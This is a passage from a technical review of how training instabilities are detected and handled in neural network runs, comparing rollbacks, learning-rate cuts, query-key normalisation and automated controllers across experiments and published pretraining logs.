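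In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, runs with no weight decay at all (λ = 0) never grokked in the training time allowed. In a more direct test, Truong and colleagues let networks memorise the training examples and then either removed weight decay or held the overall size of the weights fixed. None of the six treated runs grokked, while all three untreated runs did. If the treatment had made no difference, this split would occur by chance once in 84 times, so even a very small experiment can be informative when the effect is large. The treated networks also seem to have stalled. Their weights had turned only about 12 degrees since memorisation, and grokking required about 47.

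Halving the learning rate still leaves half the weight decay per step, so the failed run was more likely delayed past step 6,000 than permanently ruined. But permanent damage is still possible, since the noise test shows that a disturbance near the transition can cause it. Training the failed run for several thousand more steps would help distinguish between the two explanations. Another group of runs could also help if the learning rate were halved and λ doubled at the same moment, which would keep the weight decay per step unchanged.

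For a team with a fixed training budget, it may not matter much whether learning was delayed or stopped. A model that would have learned something shortly after the budget ran out is no better at the end than one that would never have learned it. But the remedy is different, because a delayed run needs only more steps.

### Healthy transitions that look like failure

The grokking alarm signals a beneficial change with no sign of damage. In other healthy transitions, the model temporarily gets measurably worse at something, which makes a mistaken intervention more tempting.

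Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a clear example in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The test uses unfinished sentences that mention one name twice and another once. For example, "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". Choosing between the two names at random would be right half the time. At step 2,000, the Pythia model with 160 million weights was right only 31.7% of the time because it favored the repeated name. Its accuracy soon recovered and ended up close to perfect.

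The loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. An alarm on this benchmark would have gone off during normal progress, but one on the loss would not.

Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip to two mechanisms that develop at different times. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, first learn to copy the repeated name, and a head that suppresses it develops later. At the low point, step 2,000, the suppressing head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name. A thousand steps later, it directed 85% there. When Dahiya and Blondin took this head's weights from the fully trained model and put them into the step-2,000 model, accuracy rose to 68.7%.

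A rollback at that point would have been wasted, because the model would have had to go through the dip again. Changing the data order would probably not have avoided the dip either. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine further runs they examined, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. They established the full mechanism only in models of up to a billion weights and on this one task, and do not know why copying develops first.

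A much smaller model appears to go through a similar phase. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. The number of different non-words in its output peaked near step 250 and then collapsed, while the number of different real words grew quickly. They argue that people may mistake such temporary degradation for failure and stop a run or change its settings just before it improves.

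Their measure may exaggerate the degradation. Early in training, the model repeats a few fragments such as "th", so it makes many errors but few different ones. The variety of errors can therefore rise because the model has stopped repeating itself, even if its error rate is falling. They also did not intervene, so the idea that intervening would have done harm remains a conjecture.

A model's output can become repetitive before the model improves. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied small transformers that make no visible progress on an algorithmic task for a long time and then improve suddenly. During the plateau, the models tended to repeat themselves, and their internal representations of different tokens became nearly identical. The models had often already learned part of the solution by then, although both signs would look like faults on a dashboard.

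### Suppressing a structure for different lengths of time

Unlike these studies, which only observed transitions, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) deliberately interfered with one for varying lengths of time in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. In ordinary training, some of its attention heads come to link each word with its grammatical partners, such as a verb with its object. This structure appears abruptly at around step 20,000, along with a steep drop in the loss, and the model then becomes able to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Even in this healthy transition, accuracy on some of the grammar tests fell just as the structure appeared.

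To suppress the structure, they added a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended to a word's grammatical partners. In some runs they kept the penalty throughout, and in others they removed it after a set number of steps. They also rewarded the structure in one set of runs. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and BLiMP tests grammar.

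| Training | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the structure for 3,000 steps helped slightly. The structure then developed sooner and more strongly than in untreated runs, and the loss was a little lower, though this advantage faded with longer training. Suppressing it throughout made every measure worse. Rewarding it worsened the loss and GLUE scores even more, so trying to speed up a useful-looking transition could also have made the model worse.

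Removing the penalty did the most damage in the middle of another transition. At around step 6,000, a model under the penalty begins to learn an alternative strategy, which seems to rely more on distant context than on grammar. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty before this point, the model could still develop the grammatical structure. When they removed it well afterwards, the structure never appeared properly, but the damage to the model was limited. Removing it during the transition produced the worst models on loss, GLUE and BLiMP. The pattern was the same when they compared the models 50,000 steps after removing the penalty, so the differences were not simply due to some models having less time to recover.

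This experiment is better evidence of harm than the grokking test because it includes untreated runs and varies the timing systematically. But it used only three seeds for each setting, and no team would apply its penalty in response to an alarm. The penalty itself also caused the transition at step 6,000, and the harm came from ending an intervention, not starting one. A team that makes a temporary change after an alarm will eventually have to reverse it, and by then the change may have caused its own transition.

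## Experiments that hold the alarm fixed and vary the response

The grokking test varied only the timing of the response, so it could not show whether a different response would have worked better. The low-precision collapse study in which a tenfold learning-rate cut failed keeps the alarm the same and varies the response, with some runs getting none. Its controller, QK-Guard, is named for the queries and keys it acts on.

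### How attention runs away

Each attention head turns every position in a text into two short lists of numbers, a query q and a key k. The query roughly encodes what information the position needs, and the key what information it can offer. The head scores the match between a query and a key with the attention logit:

s = q · k / √d

Here d is the length of each list, which is 64 in the smallest GPT-2 model. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and scales the results so that they add up to 1. If two positions have logits that differ by 1, the better match gets 73% of the attention, and if they differ by 10, it gets 99.995%. When logits become very large, attention therefore saturates, and almost all of it goes to one position.

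Low-precision arithmetic can drive the logits up. Many teams train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only 128 evenly spaced values from 1 up to 2. Its rounding errors usually cancel out, but *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) examines a case in which they didn't. Users training GPT-2 with FlashAttention, a fast and widely used attention program, had reported sudden loss explosions for over two years. Qiu and Yao found that the rounding errors in some heads were biased in one direction and pushed the query weights the same way step after step until the loss exploded. They traced the failure to a single layer, where using FlashAttention only in that layer reproduced it and replacing FlashAttention only in that layer prevented it.

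The QK-Guard study reproduced a collapse of this kind, then used another fault, rounding the weight gradients to four bits, to test what drives the growth. Removing the part of each update along the three strongest directions of the query and key weights kept the query weights' largest stretching factor at 11.1. Removing an equally large part of the update in other directions let the factor reach 237. Shrinking the updates by the same amount did not help, and all four runs collapsed between steps 9,000 and 11,600. This suggests that a lower learning rate might fail against such a fault because it shrinks the harmful part of each step but doesn't remove it.

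### One alarm, several responses

Every 50 to 200 steps, the monitor runs the model on the same four validation sequences. It finds the largest logit for each query, averages these within each layer and reports the highest layer average. A single reading above 30 triggers the alarm. The experimenters chose 30 because it separated healthy runs from doomed ones on the original fault. Query weight size would have made a poor alarm because its ranges in healthy and doomed runs overlapped.

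QK-Guard responds by normalising, which means dividing each query and key by its own root-mean-square size. If each query and key is a list of 64 numbers, no logit can then exceed 8. A milder response, clipping, acts only when the largest query and key could produce a logit above 30. If they could produce 120, clipping halves all the queries and keys, which lowers the largest possible logit to 30.

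The study also tested a change inside the softmax. Before exponentiating the logits, the program subtracts a number from all of them to avoid overflow, which doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic. Qiu and Yao had proposed changing that number when several logits are nearly tied for the largest, to remove the rounding bias. This "dynamic maximum" leaves the logits as large as before.

| Response | Final training loss | Result |
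|---|---|---|
| Clip queries and keys | 3.67, 3.70 | both runs recovered |
| Dynamic maximum in the softmax | 6.45, 8.07 | one stuck at a high loss, one collapsed |
| Cut the learning rate tenfold | 6.65 | diverged |
| Roll back, reshuffle the data and reset the optimiser | 8.86, 9.40 | both collapsed again |
| No response | 10.61, 9.86 | both collapsed |

For comparison, guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so one untreated run had lost nearly everything it had learned. Normalising also worked, and all six runs that used it finished healthy.

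The dynamic maximum, the learning-rate cut and the rollbacks were ineffective, but nothing here shows that they did harm. Their final losses were lower than those of the untreated runs, but this is not good evidence of a benefit, because the loss of a collapsed run can depend on when it is measured and each response had only one or two runs. The rollback test was also limited, since both restore points came after the runaway had begun and the faulty arithmetic stayed in place. Resetting the optimiser causes a disturbance of its own, so the test cannot show how a plain rollback to an earlier checkpoint would have done.

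A follow-up with four seeds shows the effect of the dynamic maximum more clearly. The alarm fired at step 600 or 650, and the untreated runs collapsed 100 to 900 steps later. With the dynamic maximum, all four runs still collapsed, but 450 to 1,700 steps later than their untreated counterparts.

In the same follow-up, smoothly capping the logits at 30 inside the softmax rescued all four runs, so changes to the queries and keys may not be the only ones that work. The cap limits the logits and also weakens the gradient that reaches the queries and keys from very large logits. When the experimenters kept the limit but left out its effect on the gradient, all four runs collapsed. One collapsed at step 800, while the untreated run with the same seed lasted until step 1,500. The other three outlasted their untreated counterparts by 50 to 150 steps, so these results aren't convincing evidence that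 the limit alone makes runs worse. The successful responses all interrupted the growth of the queries and keys, though at different points in the calculation.

### Why a false alarm cost little

The alarm also fired at step 5,000 of a run with no fault. A run with the same seed and no controller crossed the threshold too and was still healthy at step 9,900, so by the usual definition this was a false alarm. The run that normalised after the alarm ended with a training loss of 3.35, compared with 3.58 for the run left alone and 3.34 for one that normalised from the start. In this single comparison, the unneeded intervention seems to have improved the model.

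On the original fault, six runs that began normalising queries and keys at the alarm ended within 0.03 of runs that had normalised them from the beginning. This normalisation is an established design choice, so a false alarm only moves the run to another workable design, and switching late does little harm. With the four-bit fault, a threshold of 10 triggered normalisation at around step 1,500 and a threshold of 100 at around step 5,000, but the final validation losses were practically the same.

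A rough calculation shows how accurate the alarm must be for such a response to help on average. Suppose the response lowers the final loss by 6 when a collapse is coming and raises it by 0.03 when one isn't. If p is the chance that the alarm is right, responding lowers the expected loss when 6p is greater than 0.03(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.5%. If an unneeded response raised the loss by 1 instead, the alarm would have to be right more than 14% of the time.

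QK-Guard leaves normalisation on permanently, so the finished model and any software that runs it must include normalisation, a drawback that the loss doesn't measure. But the team never has to reverse the change, and doing so was the dangerous step in the experiment on BERT's grammatical structure.

The evidence is strongest for a version of GPT-2 that encodes word positions differently. In six matched pairs, every untreated run collapsed and every normalised run survived. If normalisation made no difference, that split would occur once in 924 times. However, the models had at most about 350 million weights, and the experimenters introduced the faults deliberately.

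### Repairing the source, and doing it in time

A team can match its response to the cause of a failure by repairing the fault or by blocking the route through which it does damage. Both worked in the 350-million-parameter model. The untreated run ended with a loss of 8.28. After the alarm, moving the faulty calculation to 32-bit arithmetic gave a final loss of 4.03, and normalising gave 4.04. In further tests, all twelve treated runs survived and all six untreated runs collapsed.

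A team can block the route without finding the source. The experimenters kept the same threshold and response when they switched to the four-bit fault, which affected every weight gradient, and both runs finished within 0.012 of runs that always normalised. Normalising even protected a run whose only fault was outside attention. An alarm on attention logits is useful here because it detects the route as well as the problem. A loss alarm would detect the same collapse but wouldn't help the team choose a response.

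The right repair can fail if it is applied too late. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Su, Kwun and colleagues, 2025) studied number formats in which a block of 32 numbers shares one scale. If the numbers are close together, such as 0.897, 0.884 and 0.904, the format can turn them all into the same value. A small test network that trained stably in 32-bit arithmetic diverged in one of these formats at around step 5,090. Su and colleagues restarted it from identical states at two earlier steps and changed the arithmetic in different ways.

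| Change | Made at step 4,500 | Made at step 5,080 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic throughout | prevented divergence | delayed it |
| Full precision when computing gradients | prevented divergence | delayed it |
| Higher precision for the values passed between layers | delayed it | delayed it |
| Higher precision for the layers' scaling weights | delayed it | delayed it |
| A slightly larger shared scale | did not prevent it | did not prevent it |

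Removing the low-precision arithmetic entirely at step 5,080 did not save the run, presumably because the errors had already damaged the weights. The experiment intervened at fixed steps and used one network configuration, so it does not show how much warning an alarm would need to give in a large model. QK-Guard had more time to respond. In one run with the four-bit fault, a threshold of 1,000 delayed the response until step 5,900, and normalising still worked.

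A partial repair can also stop an alarm while the fault continues. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, trained a language model with 450 million weights on 50 billion tokens. Training looked healthy for the first half. Then the gradients grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 higher than with 32-bit attention. Fixing a known rounding problem stopped the blow-up, but in the affected layers the errors in the query gradients were still larger than the gradients themselves. Typical attention logits in those layers still reached 40,000 to 50,000, compared with less than 10 when the gradients were accurate. After the fix, an alarm on gradient size would no longer have detected the problem.

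Another remedy, subtracting the average key before the calculation, only delayed the blow-up by about 3 billion tokens. The full repair corrected a rounding error that the known fix could not. It matched the final loss of 32-bit attention and made each step 4.7% slower. All these remedies were applied from the start, so the comparison shows which ones address the cause but not whether they would stabilize a run that is already unstable.

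### When cutting the learning rate works

Lowering the learning rate can still work, even though the tenfold cut failed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it successfully in RL in *Beyond Precision*. RL systems often generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and small numerical differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems, this mismatch grew and validation accuracy collapsed around step 300.

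Their alarm was a surge in the model's answer length, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, at around step 100. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the answer length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. Their program responds by repeatedly halving the learning rate until it reaches a tenth of its original value. It made the first cut at step 204 in this model and at step 160 in one with 8 billion weights. Training stabilised in both, and peak validation accuracy was higher than in runs without the cuts.

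The type of error probably explains the difference. In the RL runs, the gradients became increasingly noisy, and smaller updates reduced both the effect of the noise and the mismatch. In the QK-Guard runs, the errors kept pushing in the same direction, so smaller steps can slow their accumulation but not stop it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested corrections aimed directly at the mismatch, which reweight each answer or token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. Only one version prevented the collapse. Most of the others prolonged training, but the model then collapsed more completely than it had without any correction. Those corrections made the final model worse, though a team that kept the best checkpoint along the way might still have gained from the extra training. The corrections were also in place from the start.

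### Lasting faults and passing shocks

A rollback undoes recent damage, but the run will fail again if the cause is still there. In their study of quantization, Chen and colleagues found that skipping high-loss batches and restoring the optimiser only postponed the spikes. Whether they went back one optimiser state or two, the average of the model's raw output scores began to swing sharply again and more spikes followed. However, nothing in the test suggests that the response made the run worse.

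Three other remedies prevented the slower failures: penalising large output scores, recentring the output weights after every step, and using a simpler optimiser for the output layer. All three kept the rounding error small. As with the queries and keys, interventions in different places worked, but skipping batches did not address the underlying problem.

Rollback did work in Or's *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, which amplified the gradients for ten steps of a 250-step run. After each proposed update, the controller measures the loss on 16 fixed examples and rolls back if the loss exceeds its recent average by more than a set tolerance. The image classifier's weights returned to their normal size in runs with the controller but stayed unusually large to the end in runs without it. The controller also helped a small text model.

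This fault suited a rollback because the last accepted state was healthy and the fault disappeared by itself after ten steps. If the fault had been in the arithmetic, restoring the old state would have left the run exposed to the same fault, and a controller that kept rejecting updates would have made no progress.

A gradual failure might not trigger the controller. Or proves that each accepted update can raise the loss on the 16 examples above its recent average by no more than a small tolerance, but that average can also rise. The proven limit on the total rise is the tolerance multiplied by the number of steps. With a tolerance of 0.05, the limit after 250 steps would be 12.5, which is too high to protect against slow drift.

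An injected shock can show that the recovery mechanism works and that it beats doing nothing against that shock, but not how often real faults are as sudden and short-lived, or how many false alarms the controller would raise in a run lasting weeks. According to Or, the shock does not represent the range of natural instabilities.

### A controller that can decline to act

All these controllers apply a response that someone chose in advance. In *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026), a language model instead chooses among several responses or does nothing. The model reviews the run on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm. It receives recent measurements, the current settings, and a record of its earlier interventions and their results. A separate program blocks any change outside preset limits.

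In one test, a small language model was trained on only 2,000 children's stories so that it would memorise them. The manager could change the learning rate, two settings that discourage memorisation, and the weight of a secondary task. Over three runs it made 57 decisions. It intervened 9 times and chose no action 46 times, and the other two replies were invalid, so the system treated them as no action. The final validation loss averaged 0.90, against 1.97 without the manager. Rao and Advani point out that stopping training early could also have limited the damage.

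They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, starting from settings that were either too aggressive or too cautious. The manager raised the rate of safe success from 12% to 76% with the aggressive settings and from 41% to 71% with the cautious ones. It had the same instructions in both cases but responded differently. For example, it lowered the learning rate for the arm's control network in the aggressive runs and raised it in the cautious ones. Across these six runs, it intervened 86 times and declined to act 58 times.

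These results show that the policy as a whole worked better than leaving the bad settings alone. No run tested the alternative at each decision, so it is unclear whether each intervention helped or each decision to wait was right. The manager's predictions were fully correct after 64 of the 86 interventions on the robot arm, but even in those cases the run might have improved without the intervention.

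In one run with the aggressive settings, withholding the record of earlier interventions led the manager to intervene at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 when it had the record. It repeatedly reduced the arm's random exploration and raised the penalty for collisions before earlier changes had had time to take effect. Safe success fell to 66%, from an average of 76% over three runs with the record.

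The extra interventions may have caused the drop, but with one run compared against three, a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Even without the record, the manager did far better than no response, which gave 12%. The record may still be worth keeping because a controller that receives only the current readings cannot distinguish an untreated problem from one that its last change is already correcting.

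## What the logs of large pretraining runs show about rollbacks

The controlled experiments used models small enough to train many times. Teams usually train a very large model only once, but some publish logs that show how often problems occur, what engineers do about them and whether they recur. *K2-Horizon* provides an unusually detailed recent record. The team rolled back 40 times while pretraining its largest model, which has 375 billion weights, and at one stage resumed the run from the same checkpoint more than 40 times.

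### How the K2-Horizon monitor works

Every 30 minutes, a program reads the loss at each step over the last 35 minutes. It applies the strict test (ten steps above 0.97, with a peak above 1.2) to determine whether to relaunch the run, and the looser test to determine whether to alert the team. A damaged run can therefore continue for up to 30 minutes before the program responds.

One wide spike in the first phase began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still above normal 433 steps after the spike began. For a spike flagged at step 84,114, the monitor rolls the run back to step 84,000, even if the run has saved newer checkpoints since, because those may be damaged. Engineers can go back further. In this case the run resumed from step 82,001, and the replay passed the same steps without trouble.

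The monitor does not count its relaunches, so if a spike recurs after each one, the monitor can keep returning to the same checkpoint until a person steps in.

### Spikes kept and spikes discarded

To count spikes, the team uses a separate definition that adapts to the noise in the loss:

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is of the losses in the most recent 1% of the run, and MAD is those losses' median distance from it. For normally distributed noise, multiplying MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. A spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

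This definition is much more sensitive than the restart rule. In the one-step spike that raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07, z reached about 15, so one unit of z was a change in loss of about 0.012. On that scale, a loss just above 0.95 counts as a spike, but the restart rule requires a loss above 1.2, or a z of about 26. The median spike in the first phase peaked at a z of about 17, or a loss of roughly 1.09.

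In the table, kept spikes lie on the path of checkpoints that led to the final model, and discarded spikes lie on branches that the team abandoned when it resumed from a checkpoint.

| Model size (weights) | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
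| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

A spike in the largest model usually led to a restart from the latest checkpoint. Of that model's 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike. The largest rollback discarded about 140 billion tokens of training.

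In the first phase, 69% of the largest model's spikes fell on discarded branches. This figure doesn't measure the share of spikes that rollbacks spared the final model, because a run that hits a spike, rolls back and hits it again adds two to the count. If all of the forty-odd resumes from one checkpoint ended in a spike, they account for more than a fifth of the 184 discarded spikes. Some discarded spikes might also have passed without a rollback. The team had no comparison run that ignored the spikes, so the log cannot show whether removing them improved the final model.

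Results from the smaller models suggest that many spikes do little lasting damage. Training continued without a rollback after 225 of the 226 spikes in the model with 3.7 billion weights. Four of the models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. They had between 33 and 509 spikes, but their loss curves nearly coincide when each is divided by its final loss. This scaling would hide a loss that was higher by the same proportion throughout training, so the spikes could still have done some harm.

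The comparison also makes it unlikely that the data alone causes spikes. The models with 7 and 32 billion weights saw the same batches in the same order, yet one had 509 spikes and the other 105.

A high learning rate may explain why spikes continued late into training. In the earlier *K2-V2* run, which lowered its learning rate gradually, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. Of the K2-Horizon models, only the smallest lowered its rate during pretraining, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40%, compared with 52% for the 32-billion-weight model, which kept its rate at the peak. The K2-Horizon team presents this explanation as a hypothesis because the runs also differed in other ways.

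The largest model's later training gives it mixed support. Over 57,000 further steps at mostly lower learning rates, the final trajectory had only twelve spikes, ten of them marginal. But the team rolled back three times, or about five times per 100,000 steps, which is no less often than in the second phase of pretraining. These rollbacks were shorter, at most 1,249 steps each.

### The same spike, again and again

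The most persistent spike came late in the first phase, near step 199,555, and kept returning when the run resumed from step 199,500. Across ten resumes, only six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. In one attempt, the loss passed 9 at step 199,540 and the run stopped at step 199,543. That was too soon for the ten-step rule, so an engineer or another mechanism must have stopped it.

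The run then went back to step 196,000, and this replay passed the trouble spot without a spike. So did four later resumes from step 199,500. If the deeper rollback had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 77 chance of all five spikes coming before it. But the team doesn't specify whether the four later resumes used the original checkpoint or a new one saved during the replay. If they used the new one, all four depended on the same successful replay, so the evidence is weaker than five separate successes would be. If they used the original, resuming from that checkpoint didn't always cause a spike, and the earlier failures were partly bad luck.

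The run soon spiked again, near steps 199,860 and 199,900 and then near step 200,520. It resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past the last spike only after a rollback to step 200,000. That rollback went back 500 steps from the second checkpoint, whereas the earlier one had gone back 3,500 steps from the first and gained about 300 steps of progress before the next spike.

The repeated attempts used little computation. Each covered only about 20 steps before the spike, so forty of them add up to roughly 800 steps. The lost time may have been more significant. If an average of 15 minutes passed between each failure and the monitor's next reading, forty failures would take ten hours, not counting the time to reload the model.

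The team left this loop without a guard on purpose. Repeated failures at one step draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint, and the engineer decides how far to go back. Leaving that decision to a person makes sense, because the depth that worked differed so much between the two places. But the team could also alert the engineer by counting failures. If each attempt had a one in six chance of passing, as near step 199,538, a run of 17 failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so an alert after that many, or far fewer, would have little downside.

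Google's team used a different method on PaLM, which has 540 billion weights and had roughly 20 spikes, according to Sakip and colleagues. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the engineers went back to about 100 steps before a spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and that the spike did not return.

Skipping a few hundred batches takes much less compute than repeating 3,500 steps, which was about 117 billion tokens for K2-Horizon. But PaLM's team changed both the starting point and the data, and neither team tried both methods on the same spike. In the much smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained, skipping suspect batches only postponed the spikes.

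### Narrow spikes and wide ones

The monitor in *K2-V2* has the same two tiers, alerts and restarts. It uses a wider window for restarts because the team considered a spike's width as well as its height. The team left narrow spikes alone because they often correct themselves, but rolled back after wide ones because it had observed that they sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks.

Ant Group's Ling team makes the same distinction between narrow and wide spikes in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of a language model with 290 billion weights. Narrow spikes lasted a few steps and had little effect, while wide ones could reduce benchmark scores to near chance. When a wide spike first occurred, the system skipped the update, saved the data and retried the step. It later returned the saved data to random batches so the examples were not lost. If the spike persisted,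 the system lowered the learning rate for the affected step.

Unlike a rollback, this response discards almost no training, and it lowers the learning rate only temporarily. The Ling team found it relatively effective compared with leaving spikes alone, and the loss curve was smoother after the change. This is some evidence of a benefit, but one comparison of training curves does not establish that the final model was better. The team also combined the rule with other stabilising measures, including a penalty on extreme scores in the part of the model that assigns tokens to specialised subnetworks. The team credits the combination for a run with no wide spikes.

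Ignoring narrow spikes has more direct support. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes two sizes of a model trained on biological sequences, molecular structures and text for about 36,400 steps. Both had several short spikes, and the team did not intervene. To check for hidden damage, the team compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data. The validation losses were about the same, and later checkpoints continued to improve.

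This test could miss a small setback, because the model trains for some time between the two checkpoints and might have improved more without the spike. But it would probably reveal serious damage, and it takes much less compute than a twin run. A team that saves regular checkpoints can repeat it after any spike that goes away on its own.

### Acting on early signs

In the largest K2-Horizon run, the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient, gave almost no early warning that would let a team act before a spike instead of repairing the damage afterwards. The team modelled the chance that a spike begins at each step, allowing for recent spikes and restarts. Each standard deviation by which the gradient norm was elevated over the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Readings from 11 to 100 steps before the spike did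 not measurably improve the prediction.

Even the ten-step signal would make a poor alarm, because most of its alarms would be false. On the first phase's final trajectory, a spike began about once in 2,500 steps. When the norm was three standard deviations above normal, the chance of a spike beginning at the next step would be about seven times higher, or roughly one in 370. The team also cautions that the rise in the norm may be the beginning of the spike itself.

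Early signs were clearer in a run by Marin, a project that develops language models in public. The loss spiked far more often in its 32-billion-parameter model than in its smaller one, though for about 70,000 steps it recovered quickly each time. The gradient norm was usually about 0.2 but often rose well above that before a spike, so at step 56,400 the team lowered the gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2.

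That didn't stop the spikes. The team had also noticed that unusually large optimiser updates came before the jumps in the gradient norm. At about step 72,200, it began clipping updates more than two standard deviations above their recent average. It also added a rule that skipped such updates. These measures softened the spikes but never removed them. The update clipping was accidentally off for a few thousand steps between 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made the run less stable.

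Around step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not return to its earlier level. The jump was small in absolute terms, as Marin noted in a separate 2025 account, so an alarm based on height alone might have missed it. The team then tried several repairs from the checkpoint at step 80,000.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the optimiser state, with update statistics from the last good checkpoint | stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
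| Switch to a different optimiser, Muon | looked promising at first, then the loss climbed |
| Normalise queries and keys, and warm the learning rate up again | spikes disappeared |

The successful repair is the same change that rescued the small models in the QK-Guard experiments. It raised the loss at first, but the model caught up within 6.5 to 10 billion tokens, or about 200 to 300 steps, according to Marin's two accounts. The run continued for another 80,000 steps before the final stage of training.

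This comparison is more informative than most logs because the repairs started from the same weights. Rebuilding the optimiser and switching to Muon did not help, but there was no untreated continuation over the same steps to compare them with, so there is no evidence that they did harm. The team also had little time to tune Muon. Each repair was run only once, and the successful one changed both the learning rate and the attention layers.

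The Marin team does not list a lower learning rate among its repairs, although its peak rate of 0.0007 was nearly five times that of the 32-billion-weight K2-Horizon model. Marin's rate was not necessarily too high, because the best rate depends on the batch size and other settings. The team acknowledges that other groups have trained larger models without normalising queries and keys, and that better settings alone might have been enough.

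Lowering the learning rate appears to have helped in an older run, Meta's training of a language model with 175 billion weights. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, and training recovered. Early in the run, the team also found that lowering the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3 improved stability.

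The OPT team trained in 16-bit arithmetic and multiplied the loss by an adjustable number to keep small gradients from vanishing. This number often crashed towards zero when the loss diverged. The team restarted from checkpoints at which the number was still at least 1, and after which the activations in the model's final layer shrank instead of growing without limit. Choosing checkpoints this way makes recovery more likely even without a lower learning rate, so we can't tell from the log how much the lower learning rate helped.

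Other changes worked less well. Switching to a simpler optimiser stalled progress, and the team soon switched back. Resetting the loss multiplier rescued the run after some divergences but not others. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, so most of the run's restarts were not responses to the loss.

### Runs that did not recover unaided

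Leaving loss spikes alone would have ruined some models. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes MIST, a family of models that learn from text descriptions of molecules. When the researchers scaled up training, the loss sometimes jumped and did not come back down however long training continued, so a run that nobody stopped would use up its computing budget without converging.

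They looked for the cause by changing one part of the set-up at a time.

| Change | Effect on the spikes |
|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic, different hardware or a different way of splitting molecules into tokens | none |
| Different random orders of the data | spikes still occurred |
| More weight decay | delayed them |
| Smaller batches | brought them forward |
| Fewer than ten layers | no spikes |
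| A much lower learning rate | prevented them, but training was slower and the final loss higher |

The remedy was to lower β₂, which makes the optimiser's average of squared gradients respond faster, and to normalise the inputs to each layer's calculations. Lowering β₂ is consistent with the small-model experiments of Bai and colleagues.

MIST is good evidence that a team should not wait indefinitely for a spike to pass. It is weaker evidence for any particular response to an alarm, because the changes that worked were to the run's setup. A plain rollback would have kept the settings that produced the spikes, and reshuffling the data did not prevent them, so the run would probably have spiked again. The low learning rate prevented the spikes but produced a worse model than the full remedy, so judging it by the number of spikes would have overrated it.

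*IntFold* (2025), a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, had a similar problem, with repeated spikes that prevented it from converging. The team traced them to an extremely large internal signal and began skipping any training example for which that signal exceeded 40,000. If the gradient norm still passed a limit, the run went back to an earlier checkpoint and drew new batches. These steps may have kept the run going, but the team considers the model's design the likely underlying cause, because adding extra normalisation, including of queries and keys, made spikes much rarer.

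Rolling back can also work when a run does not recover on its own. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a run whose loss spiked and never returned to its earlier course. Training then resumed from the averaged weights of several checkpoints from before the spike, got past the spike, and continued along the original trajectory.

The response clearly helped, since the run without it failed. But an ordinary rollback to one of those checkpoints might have worked too. Averaging has its own effect, and the K2-Horizon team uses it at the end of pretraining instead of lowering the learning rate.

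### When benchmark scores fall

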